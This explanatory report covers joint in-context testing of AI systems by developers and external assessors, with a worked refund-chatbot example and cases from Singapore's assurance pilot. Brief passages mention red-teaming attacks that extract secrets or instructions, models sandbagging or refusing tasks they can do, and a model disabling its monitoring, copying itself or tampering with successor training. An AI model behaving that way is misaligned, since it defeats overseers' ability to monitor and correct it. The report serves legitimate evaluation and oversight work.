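# Testing AI systems in their context of use, jointly by developers and external assessors

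## What joint testing in context is, and why neither side can do it alone

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in context means examining it under the conditions in which people will use it and looking for the failures that would matter there. In joint testing, the organisation that builds or runs the system shares this work with an outside body. A bank may do this before it opens a new chatbot to customers. Companies that train the most capable models do it before a release, and lately also while their own staff are already using the model.

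A model is the trained network alone, such as a large language model. A system is the model plus everything used with it: instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, defining a system as a model within an application context and a model as the set of components considered apart from any deployment. The deployment context covers who uses the system, for what purpose, with what permissions and under which rules, and the consequences of a failure. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use; one organisation may do both. An assessor is external to both and either tests the system or reviews their tests.

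*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide by Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), gives an example of how hallucination, output that presents false content as fact, can differ across model, system and context. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot built on that model may invent a refund policy that the company never had. If the deployer also gives the chatbot permission to act, it may wrongly pay a refund. An examiner can catch the invented fact with an encyclopedia, but needs the company's real policy to catch the invented one. To catch the wrong payment, the examiner also needs the transaction records, since such a system can report an action it never took.

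The refund policy has a real counterpart. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy published on the airline's own page, customers could not claim it after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal ordered Air Canada, which had deployed the chatbot, to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the technology behind the chatbot, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular.

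### Why a general score is not enough

An evaluation is one test or measurement, while an assessment is a broader judgment that may combine evaluations with documents and interviews. Not everyone uses the words this way. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts on the testing of general-purpose models. Some used "evaluation" only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others included studies of its effects on users and society.

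The most familiar evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models. MMLU-Pro, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. Singapore AISI accepts benchmarks as a starting point but warns that a model with a strong score may still fail once a company has combined it with its own data, filters and search components, or once a conversation runs over many turns. This is partly because users usually interact with a filtered model, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, and the added classifiers and tools change which outputs a given input produces. Further training by a customer can shift the behaviour again and may even override built-in safety features. A benchmark score from before these changes therefore doesn't describe the system people will use.

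A plain benchmark average also treats every error alike, which deployers seldom do. Two deployers of the same model may reasonably care about different errors. Singapore AISI gives the examples of a hiring tool, whose owner may care most about recall (the share of deserving candidates that the tool finds), and a content-moderation tool, where precision may matter more (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules).

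*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that each test finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer, model family or brand, and should not automatically extend to another workflow, customer base or jurisdiction. For example, the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening calls for outside verification.

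Results that depend so closely on context are hard to compare across deployments, as Singapore AISI concedes. Benchmarks are good for comparison, so they are still useful to a buyer choosing between two models. The buyer needs a different test to find out later whether the finished system is fit for the job.

### In-house, contracted and independent tests

Tests are usually classified by who carries them out. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation by outsiders under contract, and third-party evaluation by independent evaluators. According to the paper, third-party evaluation can draw on far more potential evaluators and a wider range of expertise than the other two, is free from their conflicts of interest, and is faster when a new problem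 appears.

Joint testing mostly falls in the middle of this spectrum, though the people involved rarely call it second-party. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party" for assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements with the company and to whom it offers payment. Under Longpre and colleagues' scheme, those under contract are second parties. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines the term even more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes the developer's own employees in other departments.

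METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* shows how poorly some arrangements fit the labels. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), takes no compensation for this work but does accept access and usage credit from developers. Its list of model evaluations marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 are partnerships. The other three concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models, which is probably why METR could test them without the companies' involvement. For the 12 partnerships, METR needed the developer's cooperation even though it was unpaid. It is more informative to ask who paid, who granted access, who chose the questions and who could hold back the report than which party did the testing.

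### What each side brings

The developer or deployer knows how the system works and what its users ask of it. For a chatbot like the airline's, it has the fare rules, logs of past conversations, the odd cases that staff already know about, and a copy of the system with its real tools and filters attached. For a frontier model, it has access that the public lacks. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model. Those working on cybersecurity and biosafety could try it with and without its safety mitigations, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, where a tester may notice deliberate underperformance that isn't visible in the final answer.

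Outside assessors cannot run some experiments themselves. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model it released for download, by training it further. The experiments needed infrastructure that is rare outside the large laboratories, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. Their comments led to changes in the final procedure. More generally, an assessor who finds a fault can describe it and recommend a remedy, but only the developer or deployer can repair it.

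External assessors first of all bring independence from the developer. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, acknowledges that companies have better access to material when they assess themselves, and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice at the time. It still judges self-assessment unlikely to suffice, because organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's institute, adds that independence matters in choosing which risks to test as well as in scoring the results. A company can score its own results honestly after choosing tests that are too easy.

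Assessors also bring their own methods and comparisons. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic remarked that designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single research team to explore. The two companies are competitors with a stake in the results, so the exercise supports the case for fresh methods more than the case for independence. An assessor that has tested many developers' models can also tell whether a result is unusual. UK AISI periodically tests publicly available systems to build baselines for such comparisons.

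Developers and external assessors can sometimes test without each other. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's internal testing can be enough where the stakes are modest, and external assessors have found faults without help; Longpre and colleagues cite an external study of possible gender and racial bias in LinkedIn's talent search. Working alone is harder when failure would do serious harm and other people have to rely on the result. A developer's favourable report then invites suspicion of leniency, and an external assessor often sees too little of the system. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most evaluators of frontier models get only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that developers decide who receives access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models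 uninvited risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Cooperation gives an assessor access, but it also makes the assessor dependent on the party under test. To write realistic refund cases, an assessor needs the airline's rules, its logs and hours of its staff's time. The airline supplies all of these, along with its own view of which failures matter. The better the test fits the deployment, the more the assessor has probably adopted the deployer's view, and the more it depends on the deployer's goodwill to be invited back. OpenAI states that no payment depends on an assessment's results, which removes the most direct incentive to report favourable ones. It also reviews and approves its assessors' publications, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies have no reason to invite scrutiny when testing is voluntary, and that evaluators have a conflict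 of interest when companies commission and pay them. UK AISI describes the outside evaluator as both an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to them, and an assessor has to be both at once.

### Origins

Joint testing in context has two histories, which ran separately for some time. One is a series of calls for evaluation in context. In March 2024, NTIA proposed auditing whether an AI system is fit for purpose in its "intended, likely, or actual deployment context". That July, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that nobody can test the safety of a general-purpose model in isolation, because safety also depends on the users, the interface and the tools the model can access. The institute saw value in laboratory tests and wanted context-specific tests alongside them. It contrasted AI systems with paracetamol, whose millions of uniform tablets share known uses and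 risks, whereas each deployment of an AI system may differ from the last.

The other history is of outside access to unreleased models. In early 2023 a team under Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* describes the centre as a "third-party evaluator" in partnership with the two companies. The team mainly looked for the ability to gain resources and evade human oversight without help. Barnes justified the testing in an interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, by saying that someone should check whether potentially dangerous systems are safe before developers release them. The team later became METR.

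Governments then began testing models too. UK AISI started building its testing team in November 2023 and was soon examining models before release, though it thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe. In November 2024, US AISI (2024) published a technical report on its pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the model's cyber and software skills. The testers had the access that advocates of testing in context lacked, but they mostly measured general capability, not performance in a particular workplace or with a particular group of users.

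### Two settings

Joint testing now takes place in two settings. In the first, an assessor tests an application for the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital with a documentation tool. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot brought in outside testers for applications of this kind. In the second, an assessor tests a frontier model at the company that trains it.

A frontier model has a deployment context even before anyone outside the company has used it, because the company's own staff use it, often with wide permissions over code and computing resources. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that some of the gravest risks arise at this stage. A model with goals of its own might start running copies of itself without authorisation, or tamper with the training of its successor. The likelihood depends partly on the company's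 procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was becoming an embedded assessor, one that works inside the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) rests on the same idea. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI, and METR assessed the companies rather than any one model. By November 2026 OpenAI had begun its first phase of embedded assessments.

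The settings differ most in who holds the inside knowledge. A frontier company holds nearly all of it. In an application, it is usually split between the developer and the organisation using the AI, and Kalkar and colleagues observe that organisations which adopt other companies' AI rarely have the developer information that testing in context requires. An airline that licenses a model can give an assessor its refund rules and chat logs, but it probably cannot explain what the developer changed in last month's update.

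## Turning a deployment context into claims that can be tested

An assessor can learn how people will use a system from the deployer's refund rules and chat logs. Scoping is the work of then deciding which failures to test for and how many are acceptable. It produces a short list of claims. A claim is a specific statement about the system, with its conditions and limits, that evidence can support or refute. "The assistant is safe" isn't a claim in this sense, because nobody could say which result would refute it.

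Singapore AISI's July 2026 guide covers most of the steps. Singapore AISI adapted them from the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which consulted more than 60 companies on them. This section illustrates the steps with a fictitious online retailer, whose chat assistant can pay refunds of up to $200 and handles 50,000 conversations a month.

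### From a description to a list of failures

The retailer and its assessor begin by writing down the assistant's deployment context. The users are logged-in customers, most of them honest but a few trying to cheat. They want to track a parcel or get a refund. The assistant can read a customer's orders and send money to a card. It must follow the returns policy, which allows refunds within 30 days on unused goods, and consumer law, which may entitle customers to more.

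Real descriptions can be just as plain. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, published *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), a case study of the chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. Passengers and the general public use the chatbot on the airport's website and app to ask about check-in, transit, shops and transport.

The next step is to list what could go wrong. Singapore AISI suggests going through the system's features and asking how each could fail, in routine use and under attack. Tools can also fail by returning garbled output or not responding. If the retailer's payment service is slow to confirm a refund, for instance, the assistant may try again and pay twice. AI Verify Foundation recommends checking records of past use for cases where staff ignored or overruled a system's output, so the retailer could look up every refund that its staff later reversed.

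For each failure, the two parties estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, including any legal consequences. They also look at the safeguards already in place. Singapore AISI's guide has evaluators ask which risks the safeguards leave open, and which would emerge if a safeguard failed. The retailer's first sheet might look like this:

| Failure | Who loses | Likelihood | Harm | Existing safeguard | Decision |
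|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund of $200 or less against policy | Retailer | Medium | Up to $200 each time | Policy text in the assistant's instructions | Test |
| Pays a refund of more than $200 | Retailer | Very low | Possibly large | Payment software rejects it | Check the payment software separately |
| Sends a refund to a card that did not pay for the order | Customer, then retailer | Low | High | Customer login | Test, including under attack |
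| Makes an offensive remark | Customer; retailer's reputation | Low | Usually low | Content filter | Leave untested for now |

The payment software enforces the $200 limit, so a customer can't get around it by persuading the assistant, and an ordinary software test will show whether it works. But the limit doesn't stop a customer from persuading the assistant to issue four refunds of $150. The policy text is a weaker safeguard because the model may misread it, or a persistent customer may persuade the model to ignore it. So the failure in the top row, though it looks minor, needs more testing than the potentially expensive one below it.

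### What 17 deployers chose to test

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched in February 2025, provides the best public record of organisations making these choices. It paired 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

AI Verify Foundation lists five ground rules for the exercise. The application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound, for example). It had to be live or on its way to going live, which excluded proofs of concept. The exercise had to consist of technical testing, not a review of whether the deployer followed proper processes. The tester had to examine the application, not just its underlying model, and could not be the organisation that built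 or deployed it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users. Twelve served people inside an organisation, and five served customers or citizens.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the web version of the pilot's report, each deployer defined the risks that mattered most to it, and the pilot had time to test only some of them. A case could cover several risks. The most common was inaccuracy, which included incomplete answers and a lack of robustness and was tested in 15 of the 17 cases. Testers looked for breaches of rules specific to the use, such as financial regulations, in nine cases, and for unsafe content also in nine. Tests covered reputational damage and unfair bias in five cases each, security and inappropriate disclosure of data in three each, and a lack of transparency towards users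 in one. The emphasis on accuracy makes sense, since 15 of the applications summarised text and 13 answered from retrieved documents.

The concerns behind these broad categories were much more specific. Changi General Hospital worried that its summarising tool would extract wrong facts from a patient's reports or recommend the wrong follow-up. Checkmate, which runs a fact-checking service for suspected scams, worried that attackers would get it to label fraudulent messages as authentic. A main concern for Fourtitude, whose customer-service chatbot is meant for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, was content that might offend the country's religious, cultural and racial sensitivities.

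AI Verify Foundation found that deciding what to test was harder in practice than in theory. The published lists of AI risks are long and keep changing. Many of the tasks had never been automated, so there were few precedents for a good or bad outcome. The output was often free text, and people can disagree about whether a summary, for example, is good enough.

The participants dealt with the long lists in two ways. Some started from a comprehensive risk framework and narrowed it down by rating how much each risk mattered for the application. PwC did this with Standard Chartered, Parasoft with the technology company NCS, and Aiquris with the software firm ultra mAInds. Standard Chartered's application drafts emails to wealth-management clients, where careless investment advice could break the law or the bank's own rules. Others started from what the deployer and the people affected cared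 about, and left the regulatory frameworks aside at first. AIDX did this with Fourtitude, and PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI did it with Changi Airport. The foundation considers a full list more reassuring where compliance is a major concern, while starting from the stakeholders is often faster but may leave the deployer having to justify decisions afterwards.

The two methods also miss different things. A general list makes familiar risks harder to forget, but it may omit a failure specific to the service. One of the airport's priorities was false refusal, in which the chatbot declines a question it should have answered. IMDA's starter kit did not include this risk when it first went out for consultation. It covered four others: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. Starting from people's fears can catch a failure like false refusal, but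 the result depends heavily on who takes part. The pilot's successor, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), combines the two approaches. It sets out the four general risks beside considerations specific to each use, including unfair treatment of users and a lack of human oversight or recourse.

### Writing the claims

Once a risk is chosen, it has to be restated as something measurable, and small differences in wording can change the result. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of faithfulness, a common measure of whether an answer agrees with its source documents. It can mean that the sources support everything in the answer, or only that they contradict nothing in it. A hospital summary containing an invented but plausible detail would fail under the first definition and pass under the second. Measures of completeness can also mislead if they give every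 fact equal weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report may be worthless without the number of polyps, however complete the rest is. For this reason the foundation wants a subject expert to approve each measure.

The retailer and its assessor settle on three claims:

- In ordinary use, the assistant pays a refund against the returns policy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.
- The assistant never sends a refund to a card that did not pay for the order, even when a user tries to deceive it.
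- The assistant refuses refunds that the policy allows no more often than the retailer's human agents do on the same requests.

All three claims apply to one version of the assistant, with its current instructions and tools, and to the returns policy in force on the day of the test. The retailer's sheet had no row for the claim about refusals. The assessor proposed it after noticing that nobody had listed the case of a customer who is owed money and doesn't get it.

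Even the claim about wrong payments is ambiguous. At 50,000 conversations a month, a rate below 1 in 1,000 means fewer than 50 conversations with a wrong refund. But if only one conversation in ten involves a refund request, the same 50 errors among 5,000 requests would be a rate of 1 in 100. The claim therefore has to specify which conversations it counts. It also has to define "against policy", because staff sometimes make exceptions out of goodwill, and if the assistant does the same, two graders may well disagree about whether it failed.

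Different kinds of claims also require different tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, comparisons between models, and claims about how well safeguards hold. To find out what a model can do, testers should try hard to draw out its best performance. A fair comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. For safeguards, OpenAI recommends matching the test to the attacker. If a claim covers expert misuse, the assessor should mount the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, since a test with simple prompts supports only a narrower claim.

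The retailer's claim about cards concerns a safeguard. In that claim, "tries to deceive it" could mean a customer who invents a sad story or a fraudster who uses software to try thousands of wordings. The retailer has to decide which it means before the assessor can design the attack.

### Setting the thresholds

A threshold is the result, fixed before testing, that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance. Singapore AISI acknowledges that no universal standard exists for AI systems and offers two ways to set one. One applies to failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. If testing finds such a failure, the developer or deployer must fix the cause and retest until the problem is resolved. The retailer treats refunds to the wrong card this way, so a single confirmed case blocks the launch even if the other 9,999 conversations went perfectly.

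The other way is to compare the system with an earlier version of itself, with people doing the same job or with a similar system in the same field. Comparison is useful when nobody can say in the abstract what failure rate would be acceptable, as with the claim about refusals. But the threshold can be no better than the baseline, and an assistant may only be improving on a terrible predecessor. The result also depends on the tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Comparison with people avoids the problem of a poor predecessor but takes more work, because the retailer's agents have to handle the same requests as the assistant, and the grader should not know whether a person or the assistant made each decision.

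The limit on wrong refunds, 1 in 1,000 conversations, doesn't fit neatly into either method because it is a fixed rate above zero. Testers do use such rates. In a guest article for the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI gives the examples of a rule that at least 95% of cases must pass and a rate of one critical failure per 5,000 runs. Any such number needs a justification. The retailer might base its limit on cost. If each affected conversation contains one wrong refund of at most $200, fewer than 50 of them cost less than $10,000 a month, which its finance department is willing to accept. The retailer should also find out how often its staff make the same mistake. If they wrongly pay refunds in 1 conversation in 500, the assistant would have to do better than they do to meet the limit, but if they do so in only 1 in 5,000, it could make the mistake almost five times as often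 as they do and still pass.

When the threshold is set matters as much as what it is. Suppose the test finds 1.4 wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations and the retailer has not yet set a limit. A limit of 2 per 1,000 will then look reasonable to everyone who wants to launch. Recording the threshold before the test, with a date and the reason for it, removes much of the temptation to choose one the system already meets. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation expect participants in the sandbox to publish the thresholds they used to separate good results from bad, but not the results themselves. Outsiders can then judge whether a standard was demanding, but not whether the system met it.

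### Safety claims and safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models follow the same steps but use different terms. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the list of failures consists of risk scenarios and threat models, which are accounts of how a severe harm could occur. The framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from the company's most advanced models.

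*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published definitions for the rest of the procedure in September 2026. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. It should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions, and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. It must also state what uncertainties and risks remain.

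Here is an invented example of a frontier claim: "Whenever the model tries to switch off the monitoring of its work while employees are using it for coding, an alert reaches a human reviewer within ten minutes." It has the same parts as a claim about refunds. The users are employees, the permissions are those of a coding tool, the failure is tampering with a monitor, the safeguard is the alert, and the threshold is ten minutes for every attempt.

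To turn the retailer's three claims in the refund example into a safety case, somebody would have to argue that together they cover what matters. That argument would rest on assumptions, such as that customers will behave next year much as they did last year. It would also have to state the remaining risk, including up to $10,000 a month in wrong refunds and an unknown number of offensive remarks.

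OpenAI asks outside assessors to examine its safety cases at several stages, from training to external deployment. According to Constantin, they are meant to check whether the evidence is sound and whether the team kept to the conditions in the case. The second check is easy to overlook, but a safety case that assumes someone reads every alert is no longer valid if some go unread.

Frontier safety cases do not yet meet the standard the term suggests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. A safety case for a model with wide permissions inside the company depends on claims about misalignment, such as whether the model is inclined to act against its developer's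 intentions, but OpenAI's playbook for evaluations leaves open how outsiders should test them. These claims are harder to test than compliance with a retailer's refund policy, where the possible violations can be listed, because nobody has a complete list of what a more capable model might try.

### When the deployer picks the risks

In the pilot, the deployer identified the risks, and it had the most to lose from a bad result. A deployer has strong reason to look for failures that cost it money, but less reason to look for those that cost others money. For example, the retailer loses money when its assistant wrongly pays a refund, but benefits at the customer's expense when the assistant wrongly refuses one, at least until customers complain.

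The pilot's figures are consistent with this worry but do not confirm it. Deployers had their applications tested for reputational damage as often as for unfair bias, and for transparency towards users only once. But most of the applications were for internal use, where some harms to the public are less likely, so these choices may have been sensible. AI Verify Foundation also charts the risks that deployers considered a high priority but left untested. These total 15 across the eight categories, compared with 50 that the pairs tested. Almost a quarter of the deployers' own priorities therefore went untested, and this figure excludes any risks missing from their lists. The organisers did not seek access to the results, so they could not judge whether the omissions mattered.

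The simplest remedy is for the assessor to bring a list of risks that the deployer didn't write, and ask for a written reason for every risk the deployer wants to drop. The sandbox's organisers do something similar when they ask participants to explain which parts of the starter kit they considered irrelevant. In the retailer's case, an assessor can check a reason like "the content filter deals with offensive remarks", but not one like "not a priority". A general list would still have missed the wrongly refused refund, so the assessor should also ask who is harmed by each failure, and then talk to those people or read their complaints.

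Developers and assessors can also reserve some testing time for work outside the agreed list. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. In its September document, OpenAI says access should enable assessors to "identify risks we may have missed". OpenAI chose the four areas in which it wants them to work, but within those areas an assessor has grounds to ask to go beyond the company's own questions.

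Another method comes from OpenAI's internal procedure for training runs. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another member of staff must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent that gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond, and each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the run. An outside assessor could write such a dissent about the choice of risks before testing starts, when it is still easy to add a test. The assessor would have no veto, but the deployer would have to answer the objection or leave it visibly unanswered.

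Sometimes the deployer will refuse anyway. The retailer might agree to tests for wrong payments and wrong cards but rule out any comparison with its human agents. The assessor can still do useful work if it reports the omission and limits its conclusion to what the tests cover. It could not conclude that the assistant handles refunds correctly, because an assistant that denied every refund request would pass both tests.

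## Building the test cases, the test environment and the graders

The retailer and its assessor now have three claims about the refund assistant to test. They need customer requests to put to the assistant and a copy of the shop where it can act on those requests without moving real money. They also need a grader, which is the human expert, fixed rule or other model that scores the results.

Good test cases are often harder to get than the test environment or the graders. According to AI Verify Foundation, 13 of the 17 pairs of developers and assessors in the Global AI Assurance Pilot had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. No other difficulty affected more than five pairs. The pairs had also spent much of their time choosing risks and measures, so most ran only a few hundred test cases, though PRISM Eval and Verify AI ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many exercises took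 the two teams a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours.

### Where test cases come from

Standard benchmarks take the least work and suit failures that look much the same in every deployment. AIDX, for example, used general content-safety benchmarks on a health assistant run by Synapxe. A benchmark could also test whether the retailer's assistant insults customers, but testing whether the assistant refunds a used toaster requires the retailer's returns policy, which no public benchmark contains. Testers in the pilot avoided benchmarks when the right answer depended on the deployer's own documents.

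Past records are more realistic. The retailer has years of refund requests, with spelling mistakes, incomplete explanations and missing order numbers. However, these customers were writing to human agents, and people may write differently to a machine. The recorded decisions aren't always correct, since an undetected fraud looks like an ordinary refund. Experts may therefore have to relabel old records, and someone has to remove the customers' personal details. Records from the live assistant would show how people talk to it, but they don't exist before launch. AI Verify Foundation warns that even after launch, some applications don't keep enough detail about what happened inside them.

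When records are missing or too few, testers can write synthetic cases. Singapore AISI suggests starting with a small, high-quality set of examples, expanding it with variations and deliberate disturbances, then checking the result with experts and against real user logs. The retailer's refund specialists might write 40 requests with the correct decision for each, and a language model could turn these into 2,000 by changing the wording, the product and the dates. The expected answers then need checking, because changing "bought 29 days ago" to "bought 31 days ago" also changes the correct decision under a 30-day policy.

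Pilot testers expanded their data in several ways. Resaro took 100 typical queries from Tookitaki, whose assistant helps investigate money laundering, and removed values or inserted numerical and logical errors. Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road-safety chatbot. This is quick, but it tends to miss questions drivers will ask that the document can't answer. Synthetic cases in general seldom cover much beyond what the people who wrote the examples had in mind. To limit these gaps, Singapore AISI recommends listing all the relevant topics, failures and levels of difficulty beforehand and choosing a suitable number of cases from each.

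Single requests cannot reproduce a conversation in which a customer argues, changes the story or forgets the order number, but testers can simulate the user. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI described typical users with help from the airport's business staff, then combined its own ideas with a language model's to generate many prompts in those users' style. A model can also play the user live, as it did in a joint test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The institutes gave 12 routine office, customer-service and personal tasks to three agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. In one task, the simulated customer had instructions to be pushy and to ask which supplier had provided a delayed laptop and at what price. In Singapore's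 runs, two of the agents handled the delivery enquiry correctly every time, but broke at least one rule on protecting data in all ten of their runs.

Simulated users also make mistakes. When an agent reported that it could not find a flight confirmation, the user model invented one, with a reservation number and price. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the user model began to act as the assistant, at one point offering to look up meeting notes for the agent it was supposed to be asking for help. Most of these conversations recovered, apparently without affecting the scores. The user model invented details less often once the institutes gave it more facts about its situation and told it to keep to them. An assessor should still read the user's half of a failed conversation before attributing the failure to the system.

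Adversarial probing, often called red teaming, tests whether someone can deliberately make a system fail. The attacker can be a person or a model and, unlike a fixed list of questions, can adapt to each reply. PRISM Eval used its own tool to attack the airport's chatbot thousands of times, covering six areas of unsafe content. Vulcan acted as a malicious insider and tried to make a manufacturer's internal knowledge bot reveal trade secrets or its own instructions. Knowing the system's structure helps the attacker. Advai, for example, improved its attacks on Checkmate's scam checker because it knew what each step passed to the next.

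The retailer's limit on wrong refunds applies to ordinary customers, so the assessor has to exclude such attacks when measuring the rate of failure in ordinary use. Ordinary conversations alone would prove little about the claim that no refund goes to the wrong card, even when someone tries to deceive the system. Most projects therefore need a mixture of ordinary and adversarial test cases. By AI Verify Foundation's count, testers simulated unusual situations in ten pilot cases, used data specific to the application in nine and probed adversarially in seven.

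None of these sources works well if only one side contributes:

| Source | What the deployer supplies | What the assessor supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Access to the application | The benchmark, and a reason why it fits the use |
| Past or live records | The records, and staff who know the correct decisions | A method for choosing which records to test |
| Synthetic cases | Expert examples and the rules behind them | The variations, and a comparison with real records |
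| Simulated users | Knowledge of who the users are and what they want | The model that plays them, and a review of its conversations |
| Adversarial probing | Permission, and details of the system's inner steps | Attack methods and people skilled in them |

Expert time is often the scarcest contribution. Participants in the pilot knew that experts should be involved early, but underestimated how much work the experts would have to do.

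### Checking the inside of a hospital's application

The summarising application at Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory report on the tissue removed. It then uses guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital hoped to use the application at scale without a person checking every summary. It already scored the summaries automatically with a popular open-source measure and wanted to know whether that score was reliable enough.

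AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the tester, SoftServe, graded the application in three steps. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, which medical experts had labelled with the correct answers. SoftServe first compared the application's final recommendations with the experts'. It then did the same for the eight key facts the application had extracted from each report, such as the number and size of the polyps. Finally, SoftServe wrote the guidelines' decision tree as a computer program and ran the extracted facts through it to check whether the application's recommendations followed from them.

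Together, the three comparisons can locate a fault:

| Extracted facts | Final recommendation | Follows from the extracted facts? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Yes | No fault found |
| Correct | Wrong | No | The application misapplied the guidelines |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | The application misread the report |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes | The misread fact made no difference for this patient |
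| Wrong | Correct | No | Two errors cancelled out |

SoftServe found correct recommendations based on wrong facts. It suggested that several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so an error in one may not change the result. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the rule requires an early return if a patient has many polyps or a single large one. If a patient has both and the application misses the large polyp, it still recommends an early return. The same mistake would delay the return by years for a patient with only the large polyp. A test of final recommendations would count the first case as a success, and a sample of 100 might not include the second.

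The inner checks also suggested a way to improve the application, which extracted all eight facts in one pass. Extracting them one at a time, as was done for the reference version, appeared to be much more accurate. SoftServe recommended that the application also quote the words from which it took each fact, so that a doctor can quickly check details such as a polyp's size.

The decision-tree program had faults too, because SoftServe had left out some unusual cases. A disagreement between the program and the application is therefore a reason to look at the patient's report, not proof that the application is wrong. SoftServe also planned to check whether the experts' answers followed the guidelines, but did not do so during the pilot.

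To test the application's internal steps, the hospital changed its instructions so that it listed the facts in a fixed format instead of its usual paragraph. The tested version therefore differed slightly from the one doctors would use, and a careful assessor would check that both make the same recommendations. The exercise took about 30 hours of the two teams' time, and model use cost little. The scores are confidential, so outsiders can learn how errors were hidden but not how common they were. According to AI Verify Foundation, the sample was also too small to cover the variety of real reports.

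The retailer's assessor can likewise check whether the assistant read the right purchase date, condition and payment card from the order, and then whether its decision follows from the returns policy. An assistant that reads the wrong order may still correctly approve a refund if both orders happen to qualify.

### A realistic copy that can do no harm

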